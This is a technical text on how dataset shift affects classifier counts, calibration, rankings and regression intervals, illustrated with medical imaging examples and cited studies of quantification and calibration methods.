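The share of cases that reaches a human also depends on the threshold. In the Swiss programme, radiologists jointly discuss any mammogram that at least one of two readers finds abnormal, which is 6.3% of the total. Even with the separate thresholds, the system would flag 12.7%, so it could double the number of discussions.

### Counting with a classifier

Health authorities may care more about how many people have a disease than about any one patient. The simplest way to estimate this, known as classify and count, is to take the share of people the model flags. At the clinic with 1% prevalence, this gives 5.85%, nearly six times the true share, although only 5% of the decisions are wrong.

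A count can be right even when some of the decisions behind it are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If a third of the patients were ill, there would be as many false alarms (5% of the healthy) as missed cases (10% of the ill). The count would then be correct, although 6.7% of the decisions would be wrong, more than at the clinic where the count is so bad. This model's count is too high when prevalence is below one third and too low when it is above. At 80% prevalence, for example, the count is 73%. Classify and count therefore understates changes in prevalence. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the reported share falls only from 13.5% to 5.85%.

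If the two error rates are known, the bias can be removed. Let p be the true prevalence and r the reported share. The flags come from ill patients and from healthy ones, so

r = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The last part contains the false-positive rate, 1 − specificity. Solving for p gives

p = (r − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the clinic, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.01, the true rate of 1%. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021) call this method the adjusted count in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*. It corrects only the total, so the clinic still can't tell which of the flagged patients are the 495 healthy ones.

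At low prevalence the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either can greatly change the estimate. If the false-positive rate at the new clinic is 6% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate is 2.2%, more than twice the true prevalence. If it is 4%, the estimate is −0.2%, which is impossible and is usually replaced with zero. Chance adds further error. With only 200 patients, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, twice the true prevalence. A weak classifier makes these errors larger, because the formula divides by a smaller number. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the formula multiplies any error in the reported share by five.

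### When the correction fails

The correction requires sensitivity and the false-positive rate to be the same in use as they were at validation. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that both rates are guaranteed to stay the same under label shift, but not under covariate or concept shift.

If the Swiss programme had used error rates measured on the Siemens scanner to correct the 5.0% of mammograms flagged on the Philips one, the formula would have given a cancer prevalence of −27%. Using Philips error rates to correct the Siemens flags would have given 31%. The true prevalence was about 0.6% on both scanners. A negative prevalence is obviously wrong, but the error is harder to notice if the software replaces negative values with zero.

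The correction can give a plausible prevalence that is wrong. In the earlier example of a new clinic, the model flags the 14% of scans that look suspicious, and the correction gives a prevalence of 5%. That is right under label shift, but under covariate shift the true prevalence is 12%, so the uncorrected count of 14% is much closer. Averaging the patients' probabilities of disease, as estimated at the source hospital, gives 12% under either kind of shift, which is exactly right under covariate shift but too high under label shift. The clinic therefore has to know which kind of shift it faces before it can choose between the correction and the average.

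Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the same general advice: averaging probabilities is accurate under covariate shift if they are well calibrated, while the adjusted count suits label shift. Good calibration is hard to achieve because the model may have had few training examples of the cases that have become common. Calibration also matters for other methods. In simulations for *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), several prevalence estimators became less accurate as the probabilities moved further from the true frequencies, and their intervals contained the true prevalence less often.

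A shift can also be hidden inside a class. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* gives the example of ecologists who estimate the share of different plankton in seawater from photographs and group many species into one class. If one species in the group multiplies, the group becomes more common, but its typical appearance also changes. If the classifier recognizes that species better or worse than the others, its sensitivity for the whole group changes too. If each species had its own label, this would be ordinary label shift. The same could happen with a disease that has an obvious form and a faint one.

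That study simulated several kinds of shift and found no method robust to all of them. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that most of the evidence still comes from label shift. Newer work has begun to adapt the methods. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026), for example, deals with data that form a network. One of its examples is estimating opinion using training data from a different part of the population.

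### How the counting methods compare

Estimating class shares is called quantification. Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 quantification methods on 40 datasets, in more than five million runs. In the two-class experiments, they randomly left out cases of one class to vary the share of positives from 5% to 90% in the training data and from 0% to 90% in the test data. This produces pure label shift, which most of the methods were designed to handle.

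They called a shift minor if the prevalence changed by less than 20 percentage points, medium if it changed by 20 to just under 40, and major if it changed by 40 or more. (Their own limits are 0.4 and 0.8 because they add up the change in both classes.) The fall from 10% to 1% in the clinic example is therefore a minor shift, even though it makes the count badly wrong. The table gives the average error over all three bands for some of the methods, converted to percentage points of prevalence.

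| Method | How it estimates the share of positives | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | Share of cases flagged | 26 |
| Probabilistic classify and count | Average probability | 24 |
| Adjusted count | The correction above, at one threshold | 14 |
| DyS | Mix of the positive and negative score distributions that best matches the new scores | 6 |
| Median Sweep | Median of the correction at many thresholds | 5 |

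Nearly every method got worse as the shift grew. Median Sweep and DyS were the most robust, and Median Sweep did best under major shifts. Methods that correct the average probability the way the adjusted count corrects the number of flags did best under minor shifts but fell behind under larger ones. Methods that count or average without correction deteriorated most. These experiments did not include covariate shift, so the poor result for averaging probabilities is little evidence of how it would perform there.

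Median Sweep works better than a single correction largely because it ignores thresholds at which the formula would divide by less than 0.25, and the median limits the effect of any one bad estimate. On a dataset of results from the video game Dota 2, the average error was 52 points for the adjusted count, 42 for the raw count and 3 for Median Sweep. On another dataset, however, Median Sweep's average error was 42 points, which Schumacher and colleagues attribute to extreme scores and rounding. With three to five classes, typical errors were three to four times those of the best two-class methods, and Median Sweep and DyS no longer outperformed the other methods.

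An estimate that is off by 5 percentage points on average would be acceptable for a disease that affects half the patients but useless for one that affects 1%. The average includes some very hard datasets, and on the easier ones the best methods were within one point. A clinic counting cases of a rare disease would still need to test the method at the prevalence it expects.

### Decisions that compete for places

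When places are limited, the number of referrals is fixed and the threshold varies instead. Suppose a specialist can see 50 patients a week and takes those with the highest scores. One week the fiftieth-highest score is 1.2. The next week ten sicker patients arrive, and it rises to 1.5. A patient with a score of 1.3 would have been seen in the first week but not in the second, even with the same scan, disease and rule.

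Suppose someone trains a second model to predict, from the scan alone, which patients will get an appointment. It learns a cut-off of about 1.2 from the first week's data and is wrong about this patient in the second week, even if the same scan was in its training data. This is concept shift, because other patients' scans have changed the relation between the input and the correct answer. As with a drifting scanner, the cases near the cut-off are affected first.

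Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, measured this effect with applications to 199 New York City high school programmes. To rule out changes in the admission rules, they simulated the rules and kept them fixed. They trained models on the 2021 applicants, mixed those applicants with growing shares of 2022 applicants, and recalculated who would get in. Accuracy fell on the 2022 applicants and also on the 2021 applicants, whom the models had been trained on. Under simulated rules with no limit on places, accuracy stayed roughly constant for both groups.

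If a school admits from a single ranked list, a simple remedy is to rank the new applicants by predicted score and accept as many as there are places. Dong and colleagues prove that this can reproduce such a rule exactly, and in their experiments accuracy barely fell for these programmes. The remedy stops working when a school fills its places from several lists. If half the places go to the best English scores and half to the best maths scores, a newcomer who excels at English displaces a different applicant from one who excels at maths, and no single ranking can represent both outcomes. Dong and colleagues define a rule's variability as the number of admitted applicants whom a single newcomer might displace, depending on who the newcomer is. The rules in the study had variabilities between one and six. Programmes with higher variability lost more accuracy, though results were similar for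 three and six.

They also define instability, the largest number of existing decisions that one newcomer can change. Suppose a music school wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but has run out of cellists, so it has filled the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the school can admit another violinist as well, and two bassists lose their places, so three earlier decisions change. Under the real New York rules, a newcomer can change only one earlier decision. Accuracy fell faster under an artificial rule that let a newcomer change five.

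New York's own tool for advising applicants avoids the problem by simulating the admission rules on an assumed pool of applicants, without machine learning. This works only if the rules are known, and they rarely are when people make the decisions, as in hiring or admission to many colleges. Dong and colleagues suggest that hospital admissions may have the same difficulty, but they did not test this.

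## Rankings and probabilities

A clinic that can see only 50 patients a week needs a ranking, while a doctor who is deciding whether one patient should have surgery needs a probability. A shift can make one unreliable without affecting the other. ADNEX, for example, still ranked tumours well when its probabilities of cancer had become too low. A model can also get worse at ranking while every probability it gives stays correct.

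### What each one depends on

AUC compares the scores of ill and healthy patients, so it depends on which scans are common in each group, p(x|y). Label shift doesn't change p(x|y), so AUC should stay the same. Calibration depends on how often patients with a given scan turn out to be ill, p(y|x), and should therefore hold under covariate shift, which doesn't change p(y|x). *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) gives short proofs of both results.

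Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives to scan x. Draw one scan x₁ at random from the ill patients and one scan x₀ from the healthy ones. Leaving ties aside,

AUC = P(f(x₁) > f(x₀)).

AUC compares the scores of a random ill patient x₁, drawn from p(x|y = 1), and a random healthy patient x₀, drawn from p(x|y = 0). Pure label shift changes neither distribution, so AUC stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity also stay the same at every threshold, for the same reason. The proof requires only that both places have some ill and some healthy patients.

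Calibration holds under pure covariate shift if f(x) = p(y = 1|x) for every sort of scan in the source conditions and the target conditions contain no other sorts. The shift leaves p(y = 1|x) unchanged, so f(x) is still the right probability, whatever the mix of scans in the target conditions. This guarantee does not cover the children if a children's hospital uses a model trained on adults.

The calibration proof also assumes that the model gives the right probability for each input. This is stricter than calibration in the usual sense, and few real models meet it. Suppose half the patients at a hospital are young, with a 10% risk of disease, and half are old, with a 30% risk. A model that gives everyone 20% is perfectly calibrated there, since 20% of the patients are ill. If the share of old patients rises to 80%, then 26% are ill and the model is no longer calibrated, although neither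 age group's risk has changed. The proof doesn't cover this model because 20% is the wrong probability for both groups.

Covariate shift can change AUC a great deal, even when the probability for each input is correct. Suppose a model sorts scans into clear negatives with a 10% chance of disease, doubtful scans with a 50% chance, and clear positives with a 90% chance. At one hospital, 45% of scans are clear negatives, 10% are doubtful and 45% are clear positives, which gives an AUC of 0.90 (counting ties as half). At a second hospital that takes difficult cases, 10% are clear negatives, 80% are doubtful and 10% are clear positives, which gives an AUC of 0.64. Prevalence is 50% and every probability is correct at both hospitals, but AUC is lower at the second because its patients are harder to tell apart.

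### Diagnosis and prognosis

van Amsterdam uses cause and effect to predict which of the two properties will survive a move to a new clinic. He starts from a principle in causal theory, that the way a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. A shift in case-mix, the mix of patients that a clinic sees, is then a change in how common the causes are.

A diagnostic model infers a cause from its effects, such as a stroke from a brain scan. A stroke centre sees more strokes than an ordinary hospital does, but they look the same on a scan. This is label shift, so AUC should hold but calibration should fail. A prognostic model predicts an effect from its causes, such as heart disease over the next ten years from age and diabetes. A diabetes clinic sees more diabetics than a general practitioner does, but a 60-year-old with diabetes should have the same risk in either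 place. This is covariate shift, so AUC should change but calibration should hold.

Other inputs neither cause the outcome nor result from it. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so if a model predicts cancer from yellow fingers, its rankings and probabilities can both become unreliable when smoking becomes more or less common.

van Amsterdam illustrates the theory with a simulated screening programme, general practice and hospital. In the diagnostic version, test results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones. Prevalence is 20%, 33% and 50% in the three settings. These numbers imply an AUC of 0.76 everywhere. A result of 0.5 is equally common among the ill and the healthy, so it means a 20% chance of disease in the screening programme and a 50% chance in the hospital. A model trained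 on the screening data would report 20% in both.

In the prognostic version, patients' characteristics determine their risk in the same way in every setting, and only the distribution of risks changes. The probabilities stay right, but the AUC implied by his parameters falls from about 0.70 in the screening programme to 0.65 in the general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. The average risk is 33% in both the general practice and the hospital, so the drop between them comes entirely from patients' risks varying less in the hospital.

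To test the theory on real models, he used data from a systematic review of cardiovascular prediction models, including 1,170 validation studies of 342 models that reported AUC both in the original study and in a later one. He measured the change in AUC relative to the original model's advantage over guessing, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a loss of 20%. If the theory is right, this change should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Its variance was about 8.2 times as large for the prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1), which makes its standard deviation about 2.9 times as large.

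This is modest support, because only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and they covered only 11 models. The review had no numerical data on calibration, so it left half of the theory untested. Many of the validations concern the same model, so the interval is narrower than it should be, and prognostic models may have been tested on more varied populations. The division between diagnostic and prognostic models is also crude, as van Amsterdam acknowledges, because many diagnostic models use risk factors such as age alongside symptoms. Reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which pure label shift would not produce. One explanation is that clinics where a disease is more common also see more advanced cases.

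Still, the theory helps interpret validation studies. If a prognostic model's AUC falls at a new site, the hospital should check whether its patients' risks are more alike than those at the original site before refitting the model. A diagnostic model will probably need recalibration at every new site, even if it ranks patients as well as before. Van Amsterdam also argues that stable AUC with changed calibration, or the reverse, is better evidence of robustness than stability in both. If neither changed, the two groups of patients were probably too similar to test the model.

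Neither theorem covers a new scanner, since it can change both p(x|y) and p(y|x). But its errors can distort the ranking much less than the probabilities. If the scanner in the diagnostic simulation added 1 to the results of a random half of the patients, AUC would fall only from 0.76 to 0.74. The model would overstate those patients' odds of disease by a factor of 2.7, however, so it would give someone with a true probability of 20% a predicted probability of 40%.

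### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

Prior correction is the standard way to adjust for a known change in prevalence under label shift. It multiplies each class's probability by the class's target prevalence divided by its source prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of disease, which was right at 10% prevalence, but the new clinic has a prevalence of 1%. Adjusting for the new prevalence gives weights of 0.5 × 0.01/0.10 = 0.05 for disease and 0.5 × 0.99/0.90 = 0.55 for no disease. These add up to 0.60, so the corrected chance of disease is 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%.

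The correction divides every patient's odds of disease by 11. A probability of 90% becomes 45%, and 99% becomes 90%. Since the odds all change by the same factor, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. A clinic that refers patients at a 10% risk could instead keep the uncorrected probabilities and raise its threshold to 55%. The referrals, and therefore the precision, would be the same, but doctors would still see probabilities that were far too high.

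### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

A clinic that has just installed a model may have to wait months for confirmed diagnoses. The expectation–maximisation (EM) method estimates the new prevalence from the model's own probabilities. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, use the version that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It begins with the source prevalence as its first guess and repeats two steps:

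1. Correct every patient's probability for the current guess, as above.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess.

The procedure stops when its guess of the prevalence no longer changes. If the shift is a label shift and the original probabilities were right, the final guess is the prevalence that makes the observed scans most likely.

The earlier example of suspicious-looking scans shows the steps. At the source hospital, where prevalence is 20%, the chance of disease is 69% if a scan looks suspicious and 2.7% if it doesn't. At the new clinic, 14% of scans look suspicious. The first guess for the clinic's prevalence is 20%, so the probabilities stay the same, and they average 12% across its scans. Correcting them for a prevalence of 12% lowers them to 55% and 1.5%, and their average to 9%. The next two rounds give 7.5% and 6.7%, and the estimate settles at 5%,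 the same as the adjusted count.

Like the adjusted count, EM assumes label shift. If the shift were covariate shift instead, EM would still estimate a prevalence of 5%, and it would lower the probability for suspicious scans from 69%, which would be correct, to 32%.

EM also depends on good initial probabilities. Iqbal and colleagues simulated a shift among 150 classes and measured what fraction of the total share the estimate assigned to the wrong classes. This was about 35% without correction and 6.8% with EM when the initial probabilities were exactly right. When they made the probabilities too cautious, EM's error rose to 9.3%, still far below the uncorrected error. EM can't correct a probability that is wrongly zero, because it only multiplies the probabilities it receives.

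### Temperature scaling and larger shifts

Temperature scaling is meant to correct probabilities that are too extreme, as those from neural networks often are. Developers divide all the scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They choose T using labelled cases kept out of training. With two classes and T = 2, a probability of 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%, but 50% stays at 50% whatever T is. Temperature scaling therefore can't make the correction from 50% to 8.3% that the lower prevalence required. Platt scaling can, because its curve also has an offset, but someone must fit the offset to the new conditions.

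Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained neural networks on images, text and online advertising data, then tested them on increasingly distorted inputs. They distorted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. In the advertising data, they replaced growing shares of the category labels in the input with random ones. The table gives the median ECE across the distorted datasets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the datasets exceeded.

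| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertising, median | Advertising, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

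Dropout here means running one network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that start training from different random weights. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its errors grew quickly with the distortion, and on the advertising data it was worse than no adjustment. Ensembles were the most reliable overall. Five networks gave most of the benefit, and doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help.

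Ovadia and colleagues also reported AUC, which measures ranking, for the advertising test. AUC and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. The researchers split the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, into a part for calibration and a part for how well the probabilities separate cases. Most of the deterioration in the Brier score came from calibration.

These results are consistent with the theorem about covariate shift, because heavily blurred photographs are outside the range of the training data and the networks were not right for each input even before the shift. But they suggest that the theorem gives little reason to trust an ordinary neural network on poor images.

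*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The recent models were underconfident on ordinary images, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. ConvNeXt, one of the recent models, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. On a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the recent models and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

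The recent models' better calibration under shift is partly luck, because they start out underconfident and the shift lowers their accuracy more than their confidence. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time and has an average confidence of 77%. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 78% and its confidence to 74%, the gap shrinks from nine points to four. If the developers had first raised its confidence to 86% to match its accuracy, a similar shift might lower that confidence only to 83%, leaving the model overconfident by five points. Hekler and colleagues found that such adjustments can make calibration under shift worse in practice. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of another recent model, EVA, by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest.

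Calibration on artificially distorted images may be a poor guide to calibration in hospitals. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore studied real shifts in eight tasks, including chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides. They trained 420 models and combined five ways of training with ten ways of adjusting the probabilities afterwards. Models that started from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles again improved calibration, and combining them with foundation models gave the best results.

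For a single model, the most effective remedy was to add a small number of unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the data used for the adjustment. Presumably this makes the model more cautious about unfamiliar inputs. Methods designed for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones. For ensembles, adjusting each network before averaging, without the unrelated images, worked better. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration in the source conditions, so whether a more cautious model is worthwhile for a hospital depends on how likely a shift is.

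It is still unclear which type of network to choose for medical images, even with foundation models. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, an older design that processes an image in small patches, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Results from web photographs may therefore not apply to medical scans.

### Typed decision models under a change in prevalence

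Suppose a bank uses a model to sort customer messages and sends a message to a human if the model's confidence is below 90%. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after an outage four in ten are. Iqbal and colleagues studied this kind of shift for typed decision models. These take a text and a list of options from the caller and return a probability for each option, unlike a text-generating model that states its confidence in words. They need no training on the caller's task, so it isn't obvious what source prevalence to use when correcting their probabilities for the shift.

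The main comparison was between Jev, a commercial typed decision model, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model that the researchers trained separately on each task. There were five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Requests to a digital assistant | 150 |
| HWU64 | Requests to a home assistant | 64 |
| FPB | Positive, neutral or negative financial news | 3 |
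| HateXplain | Hate speech, offensive speech or neither | 3 |
| TREC-6 | Type of question | 6 |

For the two sets of requests, the models chose among 18 to 22 options that always included the right one, which is easier than choosing among all the classes. The researchers simulated each shift by drawing new class frequencies at random and resampling the test examples to match them. Only the class frequencies changed, not the texts within each class. This is pure label shift, the most favourable case for prior correction.

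The study measured how much the expected calibration error (ECE) grew under shift. It also tested how a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of the examples in the source conditions performed after the shift. The threshold risk is the share of wrong answers among those the threshold accepts. Resampling the data tends to raise ECE even without a shift, by up to 1.4 percentage points here, so the study compared each shifted sample with a resampled one that had no shift.

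On a fixed set of 50 moderate shifts, Jev deteriorated significantly more than DeBERTa on only one dataset, financial news. Its ECE rose by 1.7 points more (95% interval 1.0 to 2.5) and its threshold risk by 2.5 points more (1.8 to 3.2). Averaged over 2,000 shifts, these differences were 0.4 and 0.5 points, and the difference in ECE was at most one point on any dataset. Results varied too much between shifts for 50 to give a reliable average. The researchers had also used the financial news test data while developing their code. The study is therefore weak evidence that Jev is more fragile than a trained classifier, at least under moderate shifts.

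Averages can also hide a large rise in risk under one particular shift. Jev's average threshold risk on hate speech hardly changed, but the worst of 200 simulated shifts raised the risk by 22 points. For Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model in the same study, the worst shift on financial news raised it by 35 points. A bank that sets a confidence threshold in normal times should recheck it after an outage.

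EM helped on the two datasets where Jev's calibration was worst, financial news and hate speech. Jev has no training data for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average predicted probabilities on unshifted examples as the source prevalence. Over the 50 shifts, EM lowered the ECE by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech. Over the 2,000 shifts, it lowered the ECE by 1.7 points on financial news and 2.0 on hate speech. The changes on the other three datasets were not statistically significant.

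Using the true source prevalence as the starting point made EM worse. On financial news, the ECE under shift was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 when EM started from Jev's own average probabilities, and 0.172 when it started from the true prevalence. Jev gave the neutral class only 41% of its total probability, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. When EM starts from the true prevalence, it corrects for this bias as if it were a shift. The starting prevalence therefore has to match the model's probabilities, including their errors.

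Labelled examples from the source conditions brought a much larger gain. The researchers used them to fit a temperature and a separate offset for each class, then applied EM. The table shows Jev's average ECE over 200 moderate shifts.

| Dataset | No correction | EM | Temperature scaling | Temperature, offsets and EM | Correction with the true new prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
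| HWU64 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| FPB | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| HateXplain | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.183 |
| TREC-6 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

Even with the exact new class frequencies, the ECE on hate speech was still 0.183, more than twice the ECE with labelled examples. Most of Jev's error there existed before any shift. Its ECE on the original test data was 0.279, and it was right only 67% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. A user with such a model would gain more from collecting a few labelled cases before deployment than from knowing exactly how prevalence has changed since.

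## Numerical estimates and their intervals

A radiologist can measure a lesion and find that a model's estimate of its size was 3 mm off. Over many patients, what has changed since training determines both the pattern of these errors and whether the intervals around the estimates still contain the true sizes.

### How estimates go wrong

A constant offset or a wrong scale, as in the scanner examples above, usually comes from a change in the equipment or its settings. For example, if a scan's file gives the wrong distance between pixels, every length measured from the scan is wrong by the same factor.

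Pulling estimates towards the training average can cause errors even on the old scanner. Suppose lesions at the source hospital average 14 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and each scan measures size with a random error of standard deviation 2.5 mm. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is a fifth of the way from the reading to 14 mm, so a reading of 24 mm becomes 22 mm. This lowers the mean squared error from 6.25 to 5 mm², because very large lesions are rare and a very large reading is therefore more often too high than too low.

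Suppose a cancer centre uses the model, and lesions there average 24 mm with the same spread. This is label shift with a numerical outcome. The model still moves every reading towards 14 mm, so it underestimates sizes by 2 mm on average, and its mean squared error rises to 9 mm². The raw readings would still have a mean squared error of 6.25 mm².

Beyond the range of the training data, the error depends on the method. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating needs of buildings with up to 25% glazing, then tested them on buildings with 40%. The average at 40% was 25.4 kWh/m². Two methods based on decision trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%, because a tree gives the same answer for every input beyond its last split. An ensemble of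 neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process, which relies on nearby training examples and returns to a default value far from them, predicted 21.9.

As inputs become less like the training data, neural networks' predictions often approach a constant instead of continuing a trend, according to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). This constant is often close to the best guess without any input, which is the training average for a network trained on squared error.

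### Bias and variance

For any group of patients, the mean squared error is the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors. Friedman's bias and variance concerned repeated training runs for one patient, while these concern one model and many patients. If the model's estimate is a + b × true size + noise, then

- bias = a + (b − 1) × average true size
- variance of the errors = (b − 1)² × variance of the true sizes + variance of the noise.

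In the example, a is 2.8 mm, b is 0.8 and the noise has a variance of 4 mm². At the source hospital the bias is zero and the variance is 5 mm². At the cancer centre the variance is the same, but the bias of −2 mm adds 4 mm² to the mean squared error.

| Change | What grows |
|---|---|
| More blurred scans, on which the model is still right on average (covariate shift) | Variance |
| Larger lesions, which look the same on the scan (label shift) | Bias, if the model pulls estimates towards the training average |
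| Radiologists begin to include a lesion's rim in its size (concept shift) | Mostly bias |
| Every scanner adds 2 mm | Bias |
| Half the scanners add 2 mm | Both, by 1 mm² each |
| Inputs outside the training range | Usually both |

A hospital can remove bias by measuring a few lesions and subtracting the average error from the model's estimates. With the variance above, measuring 20 lesions would estimate the bias with a standard error of 0.5 mm. Variance is harder to reduce because the remaining errors differ from patient to patient, so a single correction can't remove them.

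### Why an interval can fail after passing validation

The simplest way to build a 90% interval is to find the distance within which 90% of the validation errors fall, then add it to and subtract it from each new estimate. At the source hospital this distance is 3.7 mm. At the cancer centre the interval has the same width, but it contains the true size in only 77% of cases because the estimates are too low. If the errors had instead been 50% larger without bias, coverage would be 73%.

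Other methods let the interval's width vary. A network can learn to output a variance along with each estimate, so that blurred scans get wider intervals. But it learns this variance from errors on the training data, and nothing in the training makes the variance grow on unfamiliar scans. An ensemble adds the disagreement between its networks to this variance, and that disagreement often grows on unfamiliar scans. But it doesn't reflect errors that all the networks share.

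*SteelAgent* (2026) reports 90% intervals for the strength of steel. Coverage ranged from 37.6% to 91.0% depending on which data the researchers held out for testing, and was lowest when they held out an entire data source. The average width varied only between 357 and 412 megapascals, so a user who looked only at the widths would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### Twelve image datasets

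The baseline study, *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023), tested ten methods on 12 datasets. The task in each is to predict one number from a small image. Six datasets are synthetic and six are real, and four of the real ones are medical. The training sets contain between 6,592 and 20,614 images, and all the methods use a ResNet34 network.

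Five of the methods give an interval for every image. The conformal method uses a fixed width, as described above. Quantile regression trains a network to output the two ends of the interval, and the Gaussian method trains one to output an estimate and a variance. The ensemble uses the disagreement between five ordinary networks, and the Gaussian ensemble combines five Gaussian ones. For each method, the researchers moved the ends of the intervals by a constant so that the intervals covered exactly 90% of the validation images. The table gives coverage on the test images, in per cent.

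| Task | Shift from training to test | Conformal | Quantile | Gaussian | Ensemble | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | None | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Number of cells | Counts of about 50–150 in training, 1–200 in test | 55 | 52 | 54 | 50 | 59 |
| Number of cells | Counts of about 50–150 missing from training | 64 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 71 |
| Angle of a chair | None | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
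| Angle of a chair | 15–75° in training, 0–90° in test | 62 | 66 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| Angle of a chair | 30–60° missing from training | 66 | 70 | 69 | 75 | 73 |
| Wealth, from satellite images | Different African countries | 87 | 82 | 84 | 87 | 87 |
| Heart volume | Contracted hearts in training, full hearts in test | 60 | 71 | 73 | 71 | 80 |
| Brain tumour area | Random split of the scans | 89 | 88 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
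| Skin lesion area | Austria to Australia | 71 | 72 | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| Area of cell nuclei | Different hospitals | 84 | 68 | 59 | 81 | 55 |
| Area of buildings | US cities to rural Austria | 64 | 76 | 70 | 77 | 81 |

Coverage was right without a shift, but no method reached 90% on any of the real datasets. Average coverage also understates how often the intervals fail on unfamiliar images. About half the possible cell counts lie outside the narrower training range. If the counts are evenly spread and coverage within that range stayed at 90%, the intervals contained the true count for only about 10% to 27% of the images outside it.

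Gustafsson and colleagues also widened the range of test counts in steps, from the training range to the full 1–200, and coverage fell at every step. It fell in the same way for the chairs as the gap in the training angles grew. Results for 80% and 95% intervals were similar.

On the real datasets, coverage was generally worse where the average error had grown more between validation and test. The cell nuclei dataset was the main exception. The fixed-width conformal intervals did best there, at 84%. The Gaussian ensemble covered only 55%, although its intervals had been wider on the validation images (1,109 pixels on average against 994). The researchers couldn't explain this. The networks' variance estimates may have become too small on tissue that another hospital had stained differently.

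### Withholding the uncertain cases

The other five methods withhold some estimates. One of them uses feature density to decide which ones. Before computing its estimate, a network turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called features. The researchers fitted a distribution to the features of the training images and withheld an estimate if the image's features were rarer under this distribution than those of about 95% of the validation images. For comparison, they tested a second rule, which withheld estimates when the network's own variance was high. The table shows both rules applied to the Gaussian method.

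| Dataset | Coverage, all images | Coverage, density rule | Share answered | Coverage, variance rule | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, wider range in test | 54% | 89% | 54% | 69% | 69% |
| Cells, gap in training | 66% | 89% | 49% | 65% | 97% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 82% | 85% | 80% | 78% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 60% | 91% | 59% | 100% |
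| Buildings | 70% | 77% | 65% | 73% | 71% |

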